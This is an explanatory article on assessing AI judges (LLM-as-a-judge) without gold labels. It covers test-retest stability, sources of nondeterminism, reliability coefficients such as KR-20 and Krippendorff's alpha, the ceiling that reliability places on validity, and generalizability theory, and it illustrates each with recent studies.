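# Reliability and validity in assessing AI judges without gold labels

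## What reliability and validity mean for an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model, together with its prompt and settings, that scores or compares the outputs of AI systems. Researchers usually call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). A developer who wants to know whether a new chatbot gives better answers than the old one can collect a few thousand answers from each, send them to a judge, and have a result the same afternoon.

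Whether to believe that result is a question about measurement, which examiners and psychologists worked on long before language models existed. In their terms, reliability is how far the verdicts stay the same when someone repeats the measurement or changes it in ways that should not matter. Validity is how far the verdicts reflect the construct, the quality the judge ought to measure (such as factual accuracy or helpfulness), and so support the conclusions drawn from them.

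The direct way to check a judge is to compare its verdicts with gold labels, which are trusted correct verdicts from experts, a known answer or an executable test. Often no gold labels are available, but a tester can still check with little effort whether the judge agrees with itself. Self-agreement is evidence about reliability, though it is easy to mistake for evidence about validity.

### Formats and uses

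A judge receives an item and returns a verdict. In pointwise scoring, the item is a single answer and the verdict is a number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a typical prompt, which tells the model to write out its reasoning and then rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In pairwise comparison, the item is two answers to the same question and the verdict is A, B or a tie. Either format can include a reference answer, which helps when the judge may not know the facts.

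The remaining common format is the rubric, a checklist that the judge fills in. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 short answers to science questions, each with a list of ten checkable claims. The model marked each claim yes or no, and the score was the number of yeses. Some rubrics instead describe each score level, and the judge picks one. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, point out that this amounts to a multiple-choice question, and they found that models favour options at particular positions in the list.

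The format depends mostly on the use. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), pairwise judging is central to collecting preferences for training, while pointwise scoring suits tasks that need an absolute rating, such as grading students. AI judges are now used for much more than testing. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes judges being used to measure a system's performance, give feedback while a model trains, and label data. Companies also use them as guardrails that check in real time whether a request is safe to answer. In medicine alone, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 134 studies that used AI judges.

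### Why gold labels are scarce

AI judges are most attractive where gold labels are hardest to get. If a program must pass a set of tests, we can grade it by running them, without a judge. There is no such test for a summary of a patient's history, so a qualified person has to read it to provide a gold label.

That reading is slow. For *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models respect the norms of research integrity, two AI judges each assessed 21,600 responses, while three human annotators read a sample of 1,000, under 5% of the total. Many studies use fewer people. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), which also presents a framework called MedJUDGE, found a median of two human evaluators per study, and at least a quarter of the studies had none.

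More money would not solve the whole problem. In safety assessment and mental health, the construct involves value judgments, and *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) argues that expert ratings remain the standard for assessing the model's ratings there. Informed people also disagree about individual cases of hate speech and other contested categories, so a single "correct" label may hide real disagreement. Researchers should probably check whether a construct permits gold labels before asking for them.

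### Observed score, true score, error

The standard account of reliability goes back to the marking of student essays. In 1888 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed, as Borsboom (2005), in *True scores*, recounts, that the average judgment of competent critics is the true one and that departures from it are errors. Psychologists later built this into what they call classical test theory. Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021), in *Part II*, an article on a popular reliability coefficient, give the modern definitions. Every observed score X has two parts:

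X = T + E

T, the true score, is the average that X would approach over endless independent repetitions of the same measurement. E is whatever separates one particular score from that average. It follows that E averages zero and has no correlation with T, so the variances add up, and reliability is the share of the total that belongs to the true scores:

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = 1 − Var(E) / Var(X)

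Suppose a judge scores a batch of answers whose true scores have a variance of 4, and the noise from run to run has a variance of 1. Reliability is then 4/(4 + 1), or 0.80. This is also the correlation between two independent runs over the batch, so a tester can estimate reliability without observing the true scores. Coefficients computed from one run cannot isolate the judge's part, as Zhu shows. Reliability also depends on the batch, because the same instrument has a higher reliability in a population whose true scores differ more, as Lane explains in *Measurement*, an online statistics text.

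The endless repetitions can't be carried out with human subjects, because a person who answers the same question twice remembers the first answer. Theorists had to imagine wiping the memory in between. A language model that receives the request in a fresh session carries nothing over from the last one, so a tester can come close to running this thought experiment.

Despite its name, the "true score" T is the judge's long-run average under one prompt and one set of conditions, and it need not be correct. If a judge adds a point to every score, T is a point too high, but E and reliability don't change. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Reliability* compares this to a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

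Zhu's experiment contains a real case, which Zhu could measure only because the ten-line checklists had gold verdicts. Zhu had built each answer to contain some of the claims and lack others. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted a missing claim 10.4% of the time and rejected a present one 0.1% of the time, which made its totals too generous by about half a point out of ten on average. Its totals still correlated with the correct ones at 0.92. This leniency does little harm when ranking answers, but with a pass mark it lets more answers through than should pass.

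### The square-root ceiling

Reliability does put a limit on validity, and the limit has an exact form. Let Y be a perfectly measured criterion, for instance the real quality of each answer. Random error has no relation to Y, so whatever the scores share with Y must come through T. That gives

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

No correlation exceeds 1, so the judge's scores can correlate with the criterion at most at the square root of the reliability.

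If a judge has a reliability of 0.49, its scores from a single run can correlate with quality at no more than 0.70, however well its long-run average tracks quality. We can therefore tell, without any gold labels, that a single run of this judge is not enough for a project that needs a correlation of 0.80.

A judge with a reliability of 0.95 has a ceiling of about 0.97 on its correlation with quality. Its actual correlation also depends on corr(T, Y), the correlation between its long-run average and quality, which reliability does not measure. If corr(T, Y) is 0.5, the judge's scores correlate with quality at 0.49. If the long-run average tracks only length, and length is unrelated to quality in that batch, the correlation is zero. The noisy judge, with a reliability of 0.49, may therefore be the better instrument. It is also easier to improve, because averaging reduces random error. Averaging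 four independent runs per answer raises its reliability to 0.79 and its ceiling to 0.89. Averaging the more reliable judge's runs only brings its scores closer to its own mistaken long-run average.

Bias can raise reliability. Suppose the quality of answers has a variance of 1, and the judge's noise also has a variance of 1. Reliability is 0.50, and the scores correlate with quality at 0.71. Now add a bias toward long answers that is unrelated to quality and has a variance of 2. The bias is the same on every run, so it counts as true-score variance. Reliability rises to 0.75, so a team that measured only reliability would record an improvement, even though the correlation with quality falls to 0.50.

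Groh (2025), in *On the Unreliability of Test–Retest Reliability*, reaches the same result by simulation and algebra, but classifies the shared influence slightly differently, as errors that correlate between two runs. Groh shows that these errors raise the correlation between the runs. Under either classification, we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the runs share a mistake or a signal.

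All this assumes numeric scores. For verdicts such as A, B or tie, analysts report the rate of agreement between runs or Cohen's kappa, which divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Both measures count the same error in both runs as agreement.

Whether a bias counts as error depends on what changes between repetitions. For example, a judge may favor whichever answer comes first. If every run shows the pair in the same order, this bias repeats and counts as part of the true score. If the tester shuffles the order, the same bias makes the verdicts vary and counts as error. A consistency check can therefore expose a bias only by varying what the bias responds to. Some biases don't respond to anything a tester can harmlessly vary. A judge that accepts a common misconception as fact will probably accept it in either order and under any wording, which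 is the basic reason consistency alone cannot show that a judge is accurate.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

The psychologist Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity belongs to the meaning someone gives to test scores and the action they take on them, rather than to the test itself. Michael Kane, another theorist of testing, turned this into a procedure of writing out the argument that leads from the score to the decision, then testing the steps that look weakest. For an AI judge, the argument might run from verdicts on 500 prompts, to helpfulness on questions of that kind, to the decision to release a model. The verdicts of the lenient judge in Zhu's experiment support a claim about which answers are better, but give poor support to a claim about how many are good enough.

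A rival school goes back to treating validity as a property of the instrument and asks whether the attribute causes the readings. On that view, someone still has to show that the verdicts are connected to the construct.

Messick named two ways a measurement can fail to match its construct. It may be too narrow and miss part of the construct, as when a judge of medical advice attends to tone and overlooks a missing warning. It may also be too broad and pick up something irrelevant, which Messick described as "excess reliable variance". A judge's preference for long answers is an example, and because the preference is consistent, repeating the measurement will not remove it. Messick also admitted that deciding what counts as irrelevant is contentious. Clear writing, for example, is arguably irrelevant to factual accuracy but surely part of helpfulness.

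*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an ordinary case of such a failure. In a system where several AI agents worked together, a factuality judge looked for statements that contradicted the facts. Agents sometimes reported that a teammate had made an error, and the judge counted those reports as hallucinations, although the agents were not asserting the false claim. The paper traces the fault to the question the judge had to answer. Three capable judges made the same mistake under the original scoring, so their agreement did not protect against it. The mistake was also more common under one of the conditions the study compared, so it biased the comparison rather than just adding noise.

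### What judge research takes for granted

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the field has studied reliability at length but validity rather little. Their position paper identifies four assumptions behind the use of AI judges: that the judges can stand in for human judgment, are capable evaluators, scale, and save money.

The first matters most, because early studies validated judges by correlating their scores with human ones. This is sound only if the human scores are sound. The paper examines how later studies used SummEval, a popular test set. SummEval's annotators had rated the fluency of summaries from 1 to 5, looking at five summaries together. One judge study switched to a scale of 1 to 3 and wrote its own definition of fluency. A second described the lowest rating as "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. A third gave no definition. All three compared their judges with the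 same human ratings, so it is hard to say what a high correlation would have meant.

On capability, the paper cites evidence that judges apply definitions of criteria that differ from those in the prompt, and confuse criteria such as fluency and relevance. Their written explanations tend to look plausible even when wrong. On scale, the same family of models may now generate the training data, supply the feedback and grade the result, so a preference those models share can affect every stage. The paper disputes the assumption about cost least. Judges are generally cheaper than people, and the objection is about harms to others, such as displaced annotators.

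The review behind these claims is qualitative and covers commonly cited papers, so it documents how researchers justify judges but cannot show how often each problem occurs. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. The review assigns systematic error to validity and random error to reliability, then discusses position bias, a systematic error, under reliability. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) even counts accuracy as part of "reliability". Readers who see a judge called reliable should check what the claimant measured.

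Six checks need no gold labels:

- Test-retest stability: does the judge return the same verdict when it receives the identical request again?
- Order swap: does the preferred answer change when the two answers trade places?
- Invariance test: does the verdict survive an edit, such as a new wording or layout, that leaves the correct verdict alone?
- Transitivity: do the judge's choices ever form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A?
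- Discrimination: does the judge separate the items, or does it keep returning ties or the same score?
- Sensitivity test: does the verdict follow when an edit makes an answer better or worse in a known direction?

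## Repeating the same request: test-retest stability

The simplest of the six checks is to send a judge exactly the same request several times, each in a fresh session, and see whether the verdict changes. The variation between runs is a direct sample of the judge's random error.

### Running the test

The items should come from the material the judge will score, including close comparisons, because almost any judge will repeat itself on a lopsided one. Adding items is usually better than adding runs. In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 plans for an asteroid-mining mission five times each. With so few plans, the 95% confidence interval for the judge's reliability ran from 0.59 to 0.87, too wide to be very useful. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) tried up to ten runs in *Rating Roulette* and found no real difference from three. A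 reasonable start is 100 to 200 items with three to five runs each, or 300 to 1,000 calls.

The tester keeps the prompt, model version, order of the answers and temperature fixed across repeats. The temperature should match the setting in deployment. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates according to their probabilities, and the temperature controls how often it picks one other than the most probable. Stability at temperature 0 is therefore a poor guide to the stability of a judge that will run at 0.7. The tester also needs to switch off response caching, because software that answers a repeated request with a saved reply produces perfect stability without calling the judge.

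It is worth spreading the runs over several hours and at least two days, because the load on the servers varies and the provider may change the model. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, add some rules that keep the test honest:

- Fix the number of runs, and the method of combining them, before starting.
- Keep every verdict. A tester who reruns a request until the verdicts agree, or drops the odd one out, has manufactured the stability they meant to measure.
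- Save the raw replies with the time and the model name that the provider sends back, since an undated name may point to a different model next month.

Evaluators also need to decide in advance how to count malformed replies. In one of Zhu and Zhang's tests, agreement between runs was 98.7% among well-formed replies, but 92.8% when malformed replies were counted as disagreements.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same verdict

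On shared servers, a model often gives different outputs for the same input even at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token and should in principle repeat itself exactly. The server processes requests from many users in batches of varying size, and with common software, batch size affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can change the last digits of a sum. This usually has no effect, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model takes, and every later token depends on that choice.

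Zhu and Zhang tested this on their own server, using an openly available model and software meant to make results independent of batch size. The judge ranked ten candidate solutions. Even with this software, 1.3% of the rankings differed between passes when the server was quiet, and 10.8% differed when eight streams of other requests ran alongside. Load alone can therefore produce this much instability, although nobody outside a commercial provider can confirm that it is the cause there.

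Some providers also let users fix the random seed, but scores can still vary. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, used GPT-4o mini as the judge with temperature 0 and a fixed seed, and the judge's scores varied over ten runs.

### Summarising the runs

The same-verdict rate is the share of items on which every run returns the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but it tends to fall as the tester adds runs, and it overstates the stability of a judge that nearly always gives one verdict. If a judge passes a random 95% of answers on each run, two runs will still agree on 90.5% of answers on average.

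Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this chance agreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between runs on the same item, and expected disagreement is what that average would be if all the verdicts were shuffled among the items. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.80 is good and about 0.67 is the minimum acceptable. The analyst can also weight disagreements, so that A versus a tie counts less than A versus B.

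For numeric scores, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences between items rather than between runs. It estimates reliability, Var(T)/Var(X).

### How stable judges have been

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three openly available judges three times each at temperature 0.6: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3-32B and a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. On 761 items from MT-Bench, a test in which the judge compares two chatbots over a two-turn conversation, alpha was 0.265 for Llama, 0.507 for the DeepSeek model and 0.563 for Qwen. Even Qwen gave the same verdict on all three runs for only 61.3% of items. Alpha was higher when the judges answered a narrower question, whether a news summary was consistent with its article, and ranged from 0.326 for Llama to 0.788 for Qwen.

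Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used fewer questions and many more runs. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared two answers to 29 questions, 50 times per question, at temperature 1. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question departed from the majority verdict for that question. The average hides a split. On 14 questions the judges were almost perfectly stable, with 2.9% of verdicts departing, while on the other 15 the figure was 23.6%. (This unevenness is why repeated runs may also serve as a warning about individual items.)

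Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were both good, and so hard to compare, and shuffled their order from trial to trial. Both choices raise the numbers. Because of the shuffling, the 13.6% includes any effect of order as well as random error, so it isn't a pure test-retest figure. In a smaller follow-up at temperature 0, with ten trials per question, the departures fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, though GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts still split evenly on one question.

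Yagubyan's judges also scored each answer on its own, from 1 to 10, again 50 times. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. These values are modest, but the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, and no judge can show high reliability when the answers differ so little.

Newer models appear much more consistent when a request is repeated. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 score 100 short texts from 0 to 10 for how well they reflected human values and safety. Over three runs at temperature 0, the intraclass correlation was 0.977, and 94% of the texts got the same score every time. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, gave 2,377 student essays to 12 judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and ran each judge at least three times at temperature 0.7. On the 977 Brazilian essays, nine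 judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single run, and the other three needed two.

The improvement is not due entirely to the models. One of the nine was Llama 3.3 70B, a close relative of the Llama that had an alpha of 0.265 on MT-Bench. The two studies used different coefficients, but the gap is so large that the task probably matters at least as much as the model. Essays of very different quality are easier to score consistently than two competent chatbot answers are to compare. A stability figure from one task is therefore weak evidence about another. It may also be out of date, since the Qwen3.7-plus snapshot from May 2026 that Zhu and Zhang tested is among the most recent models in these results.

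### When there is nothing to rank

Zhu and Zhang wanted to study whether a model could predict from a half-finished solution whether the final answer would be right, but they required the judge to pass stability tests first. They preregistered those tests, fixing the pass marks before collecting the data. Qwen3.7-plus, at temperature 0, failed both of the main tests, so they did not run the intended study.

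In the first test, the judge received part of each of four solutions to an arithmetic problem and estimated the probability that each would reach the correct answer. Zhu and Zhang sent some of the requests twice in the same test window and ranked the four solutions by each set of estimates. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.40, below the pass mark of 0.90.

Yet the median change in the estimates was below 0.01, well within the limit. In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all right or all wrong, so their estimates were nearly the same. In a typical group, the estimates for the two closest solutions differed by about three parts in ten billion. The judge's random error was some ten million times larger, so it changed the order of the solutions.

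More sampling would not have made the test pass. Zhu and Zhang simulated a version with up to 500 yes-or-no samples per estimate, which would have taken 748,000 calls, and none of 500 simulated repeats reached the pass mark. A poor retest result can thus come from the items as much as from the judge. A small pilot that measures both the noise and the gaps between items will show which is the cause.

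For the second test, the judge ranked ten candidate solutions. Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of these requests, byte-identical, at least 24 hours later and got the same ranking 78 times. The pass mark was 99. They first attributed this to an overnight change, then sent the same requests five times a day on two days. Rankings agreed 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% across days, so the instability was already present within a single afternoon and a longer wait made no difference. Five further days gave almost the same result, except that same-day agreement fell to 78% on one of them, and nothing had distinguished that day beforehand. Changing provider did not fix this. Same-day agreement was 88% for a DeepSeek model, 85% for GPT-4.1, about 78% for Qwen and 74% for a Mistral model.

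How much this matters depends on how the ranking will be used. In the next-day test, the same candidate came first in 95 of the 100 rankings, and 98.6% of the pairwise orderings were unchanged. A ranking of ten contains 45 pairs, and one swap between neighbours makes the whole ranking count as different. Someone who will only use the winner should measure whether the winner changes. They should choose that measure before seeing the data, since the same 100 replays can look like a clear failure or near-perfect stability depending on the measure. The replay cost about 0.30 yuan, or roughly four US cents, so expense is a weak reason to skip it.

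### How averaging raises reliability

If the random error differs independently from run to run, averaging k runs leaves Var(T) as it was and divides Var(E) by k. Putting this into the definition of reliability gives the Spearman-Brown formula, where r is the reliability of a single run:

reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The asteroid-mining study is a convenient example. The mission came from GTOC 12, a competition in planning spacecraft trajectories, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked each plan against 26 yes-or-no criteria. The intraclass correlation for a single run was 0.748. For the average of five runs, the formula gives

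5 × 0.748 / (1 + 4 × 0.748) = 3.740 / 3.992 = 0.937

which is the figure that del Campo and colleagues report. Two runs would give 0.856, three 0.899 and ten 0.967, so most of the gain comes early. The 0.937 is a calculation from the same five runs and not a second measurement, so it inherits their uncertainty: its confidence interval is 0.88 to 0.97.

Del Campo and colleagues scored each plan only once in their main comparison. That was reasonable because they compared models on their average scores over 100 plans each, which cancels most of the random error. Repeated runs are more useful when someone will act on the verdict for a single item.

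With verdicts such as A or B, a majority vote takes the place of averaging, and how much it helps depends heavily on the item. If a judge prefers A on 80% of runs, a majority vote of three runs goes to A with probability 0.90, and a vote of eleven with probability 0.99. If the judge prefers A on only 55% of runs, those probabilities are 0.57 and 0.63. Yagubyan's data follow this pattern. A single trial matched the 50-trial majority 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three trials, and reaching 95% took 11. On the harder questions, reaching 90% took 15 trials, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

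Yagubyan calls the mismatches incorrect outcomes, which is too strong. The reference is the judge's own majority verdict, so the curve shows how quickly the judge's verdict settles, whether or not that verdict is correct.

Haldar and Hockenmaier could check the judges' verdicts against human labels. In the task on news summaries, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for the DeepSeek model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. (These figures give equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries.) They also tried turning random sampling off, and concluded that this makes a judge stable but less accurate. The evidence for the loss of accuracy is thin, because the drop was between 0.2 and 0.7 points, no more than the ordinary variation between runs. The benefit of voting is better supported, and it arises because a vote pools three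 runs, whereas a judge with sampling turned off still relies on one.

### Noticing that the model has changed

Everything so far assumes that the judge stays the same, but providers update and withdraw models, so a judge may change partway through a project. To detect such changes, Sunkavalli had every judge score a fixed set of 12 essays, separate from the rest of the study, at temperature 0 at the start of data collection, at a day boundary and at the end. During the study, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to score any of the 12 because the provider had cut off access to it. A silent change is harder to spot than a failure like this, because even an unchanged model doesn't always give the same essay the same score, and the tester has to separate a real shift from this usual variation.

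Sunkavalli then used pairs of model versions to work out how many essays are needed to reliably detect a change in scoring. Both versions score the same essays, with each score averaged over three runs. Subtracting one version's score from the other's for each essay removes the effect of differences in essay quality, and a paired t-test then checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. With 20 essays, this method had at least an 86% chance of detecting four of the five version changes and a false alarm rate of about 5%.

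The changes were often large. On a scale of 0 to 1,000, moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average score by 133 points, and moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. A school tracking its students through the first of these updates would have seen an apparent sharp decline in their writing. The smallest change, a drop of 19 points from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, took about 100 essays to detect reliably. The size of the fixed set should therefore depend on the smallest shift that would matter. An alarm based on averages will miss an update that raises some scores and lowers others by the same amount, so it makes sense to check the changes on individual items too.

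### What repetition removes and what it leaves

Suppose that a judge's scores for an answer are off by b on average, and vary from run to run with variance s². The expected squared error of an average over k runs is then

b² + s²/k

Averaging more runs shrinks only the second term, and for the essay judges the first was often much larger. On the Brazilian essays, the typical variation between runs across Sunkavalli's panel was about 43 points out of 1,000. Averaging ten runs would reduce that to about 14. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored these essays 189 points below the human graders on average, and Llama 3.3 70B scored them 30 points above. The human scores are an imperfect standard because they came from websites where students submit practice essays, but the 219-point gap between the two judges does not depend on them.

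The judges of the asteroid-mining plans differed in the same way. Gemini 3 Pro gave ten of GPT-5's plans an average of 19.75 out of 26, while GPT-5 gave them an average of 10.75. Dalerci and colleagues compared both kinds of variation on one scale and found that scores for the same answer varied two to four times as much between three different judges as between repeated runs of GPT-4o mini.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is the clearest example, because it had so little random error left to remove. When Schreiber and Goldstein gave the same 100 texts to GPT-4.1-mini, alpha between the two judges was only 0.627. Haiku's noise is too small to explain much of that disagreement. Some of it may be noise in GPT-4.1-mini, but the rest must come from lasting differences in how the two models score. Repeating the requests cannot show which model is closer to the truth, and it cannot reveal a preference for whichever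 answer comes first if the order stays fixed.

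## Reliability coefficients that describe the test items instead of the judge

A test-retest check needs at least two runs, but exam boards have long used reliability coefficients that need only one. If a judge fills in a checklist, these coefficients can be computed from its existing verdicts, without gold labels. The result may mostly describe the answers and the checklist, even though it looks like a grade for the judge.

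### What a single run can measure

The usual coefficient for yes-or-no checklists is KR-20, which Kuder and Richardson published in 1937. Cronbach's alpha extends it to other kinds of score (and is a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha). For a checklist of K lines,

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − sum of the lines' variances / variance of the total scores)

KR-20 is 0 when the lines are uncorrelated, because the variance of the totals then equals the sum of the lines' variances. It rises towards 1 when answers that satisfy one line tend to satisfy the others, which makes the totals vary more. KR-20 therefore measures how consistently the lines rank the answers.

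In an exam, the lines are the questions and the totals belong to students. The formula has no term for the scorer. When a team applies it to an AI judge, the answers take the students' place and the judge becomes the scorer. The formula divides up the variation in scores, but it can't attribute any to the judge, because the same judge marks every line of every answer under the same prompt.

The judge's mistakes are still in the data. Mistakes that affect a whole answer look like differences in quality between answers, those that recur on one line make that line look easier or harder than the rest, and scattered mistakes look like noise.

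### A perfect scorer gets the same coefficient

In the experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and ten-line checklists, Zhu measured how misleading this can be. The experiment covered 210 answers to 15 questions. Zhu chose at random which claims each answer contained and often replaced a missing claim with a similar sentence on the same subtopic, so that the judge could not rely on topic or length alone. Haiku returned ten readable verdicts for 180 of the answers, and 4.72% of those verdicts were wrong.

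KR-20 was 0.5223 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.5231 on the gold verdicts, which contain no errors. The 0.52 therefore doesn't measure the judge's reliability, since a perfect scorer would score just as low. We can roughly reproduce the gold figure without a judge. The variances of the ten lines add up to about 2.47 and the gold totals have a variance of about 4.67, so KR-20 is 10/9 × (1 − 2.47/4.67), or 0.52. Both inputs come from how Zhu put the answers together.

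The match to two decimals is partly luck, as Zhu acknowledges. The 180 answers cover only 13 questions, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.07 to +0.07. If Haiku had made errors at the same rates but independently, KR-20 would have averaged 0.47. Instead, 46 of its 85 errors fell on three questions, and this clustering pushed the coefficient back up. A judge whose errors cluster can therefore get a higher KR-20 than one that makes errors at the same rates but independently.

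Zhu then simulated batches of answers with different amounts of variation in quality, using a judge that got 4.72% of lines wrong. KR-20 averaged 0.01 when every answer had a 50% chance of containing each claim, and 0.68 when that chance ranged from 10% to 90% across answers. The judge's accuracy also affected KR-20, which fell from 0.72 to 0.27 on the most varied batch when the error rate rose from 0% to 30%. But the two effects can't be separated using KR-20 alone. It was 0.451 for a judge with 10% errors on one batch and 0.457 for a judge with 20% errors on a more varied batch.

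Two other single-run statistics, the dependability index and Livingston-Lewis accuracy, concern pass marks, and both can be mistaken for the probability of a correct decision. With a pass mark of five lines, Haiku's pass or fail decision matched the gold decision for 92.8% of answers. The dependability index was 0.60 on Haiku's verdicts and 0.54 on the gold verdicts. It is a ratio of squared distances from the pass mark, so it need not equal an accuracy. Livingston-Lewis accuracy was 0.81 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.78 for the gold verdicts. It treats the ten lines as a sample from a larger pool and counts chance differences in which lines were sampled as error. This suits an exam board that will write new questions next year, but not a team that wants to know whether its judge applied this checklist correctly.

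### High internal consistency on a benchmark

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, computed Cronbach's alpha for four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult chatbot questions. Each judge compared models' answers with those of a reference model on five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. The questions were the test items for each criterion, so a high alpha means that models that do well on some questions also do well on others.

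Alpha was about 0.9 or higher for most criteria. The models being scored ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, and almost any scorer would put those two in the same order on almost every question. Comparing the four judges' alphas is fairer, because they all scored the same benchmark. But Zhu points out that a higher alpha need not mean a more accurate judge, since clustered errors can raise it.

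Besides calculating alpha, Feuer and colleagues checked whether the judges kept the five criteria apart, and found correlations above 0.93 between most pairs. Some correlation is natural, because a very weak model is worse at nearly everything. But a judge that based all five scores on one general impression would produce the same correlations and an excellent alpha. They also tried to predict each judge's overall verdict from its five criterion scores, which left 26% of the variance unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and around 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. The overall verdicts therefore often depended on something outside the stated rubric, or on noise.

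### Splitting the variance

To learn about the judge, a tester has to let some part of the judge vary. The standard method is generalizability theory, which Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The tester has every answer scored under each of several conditions, such as different runs, prompt wordings or judge models, then uses ordinary statistical software to estimate how much of the variance in scores comes from each source, with an analysis of variance or a mixed model.

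Suppose a model scores 200 answers out of 20, under five wordings of the same instruction, three times per wording. That takes 3,000 calls. The variances here are invented:

| Source | Meaning | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Some answers score higher under every wording | 6 |
| Wordings | Some wordings make the judge stricter with every answer | 1 |
| Answers × wordings | The wording changes which answers score higher | 2 |
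| Residual | The same request gets a different score on another run | 1 |

A test-retest study uses a single wording. If that wording favours an answer, it does so on every run, so the variance of 2 counts as signal and the reliability is (6 + 2)/(6 + 2 + 1), or 0.89. Someone who wants to know whether the ranking would hold under another wording must count the 2 as error, which gives 6/(6 + 2 + 1), or 0.67. If the scores themselves matter, as they do with a pass mark, differences in strictness also count as error, which gives 6/10, or 0.60.

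The same table shows how best to allocate four runs. Four runs under one wording reduce only the residual variance, which raises the coefficient from 0.67 to 6/(6 + 2 + 1/4), or 0.73. One run under each of four wordings also reduces the variance from wording, and gives 6/(6 + 2/4 + 1/4), or 0.89.

Estimating the components still requires repeated runs. With only one run per wording, the last two rows of the table merge, because a lasting effect of the wording on an answer looks the same as a chance fluctuation. Response caching can spoil the repeats by returning saved copies. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found that this had initially happened to 99.8% of the repeated requests in one large study.

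Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulates a larger case with scores for 120 pieces of student writing, using four wordings, three models and five runs. Agreement between runs with the same wording and model was excellent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.91 to 0.94. Once wordings and models counted as sources of error, the reliability of one score was 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88.

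Reliability depends on which judges the tester wants to generalize to. If a team will always use the same three models, their lasting disagreements with other possible judges no longer count as error. In Kishore's example, this raises the reliability of a score averaged over the three models and four wordings from 0.93 to 0.98. Kishore also built a preference for longer answers into all the simulated judges. Like any bias that never varies, it counted as a difference between answers rather than as error.

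Anand's study applied the method to 350,000 real verdicts, this time to compare AI systems instead of individual answers. Judges differed in which systems they favoured, and asking more questions does not average this out. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability can reach at most

variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance of systems × judges)

With scores from 0 to 5 on MT-Bench questions, this limit was 0.80 for a judge drawn from six current models and fell to 0.60 when Anand added three more judges, one of them deliberately weak. With pairwise comparisons shown in both orders, the limit was 0.99, so the scoring format probably matters more here than the number of judges. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also found that the choice of judge was most often the largest source of variance,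 and that temperature and further repeats mattered much less.

Reliability still depends on the material being judged when the judge varies. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, differences between systems fell to 1.9–4.2% of the variance on three of the four question sets, which lowers any reliability ratio.

### Omega across repeated runs

Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024), in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?*, had three small open models choose the best of five answers to each of 55 questions, 100 times per question, varying only the random seed. They summarized the results with McDonald's omega, a relative of Cronbach's alpha that allows some parts of a test to be better indicators than others. The runs took the place of checklist items in the calculation, so the result does describe the judge, or at least its random error.

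Omega ranged from 0.42 to 0.80 at temperatures between 0.25 and 1. At temperature 0 it was 1, as it would be for any judge that gives the same verdicts every time, even if those verdicts are bad. The same three models reached 0.99 on an easier task, marking an answer right or wrong with the correct answer in the prompt.

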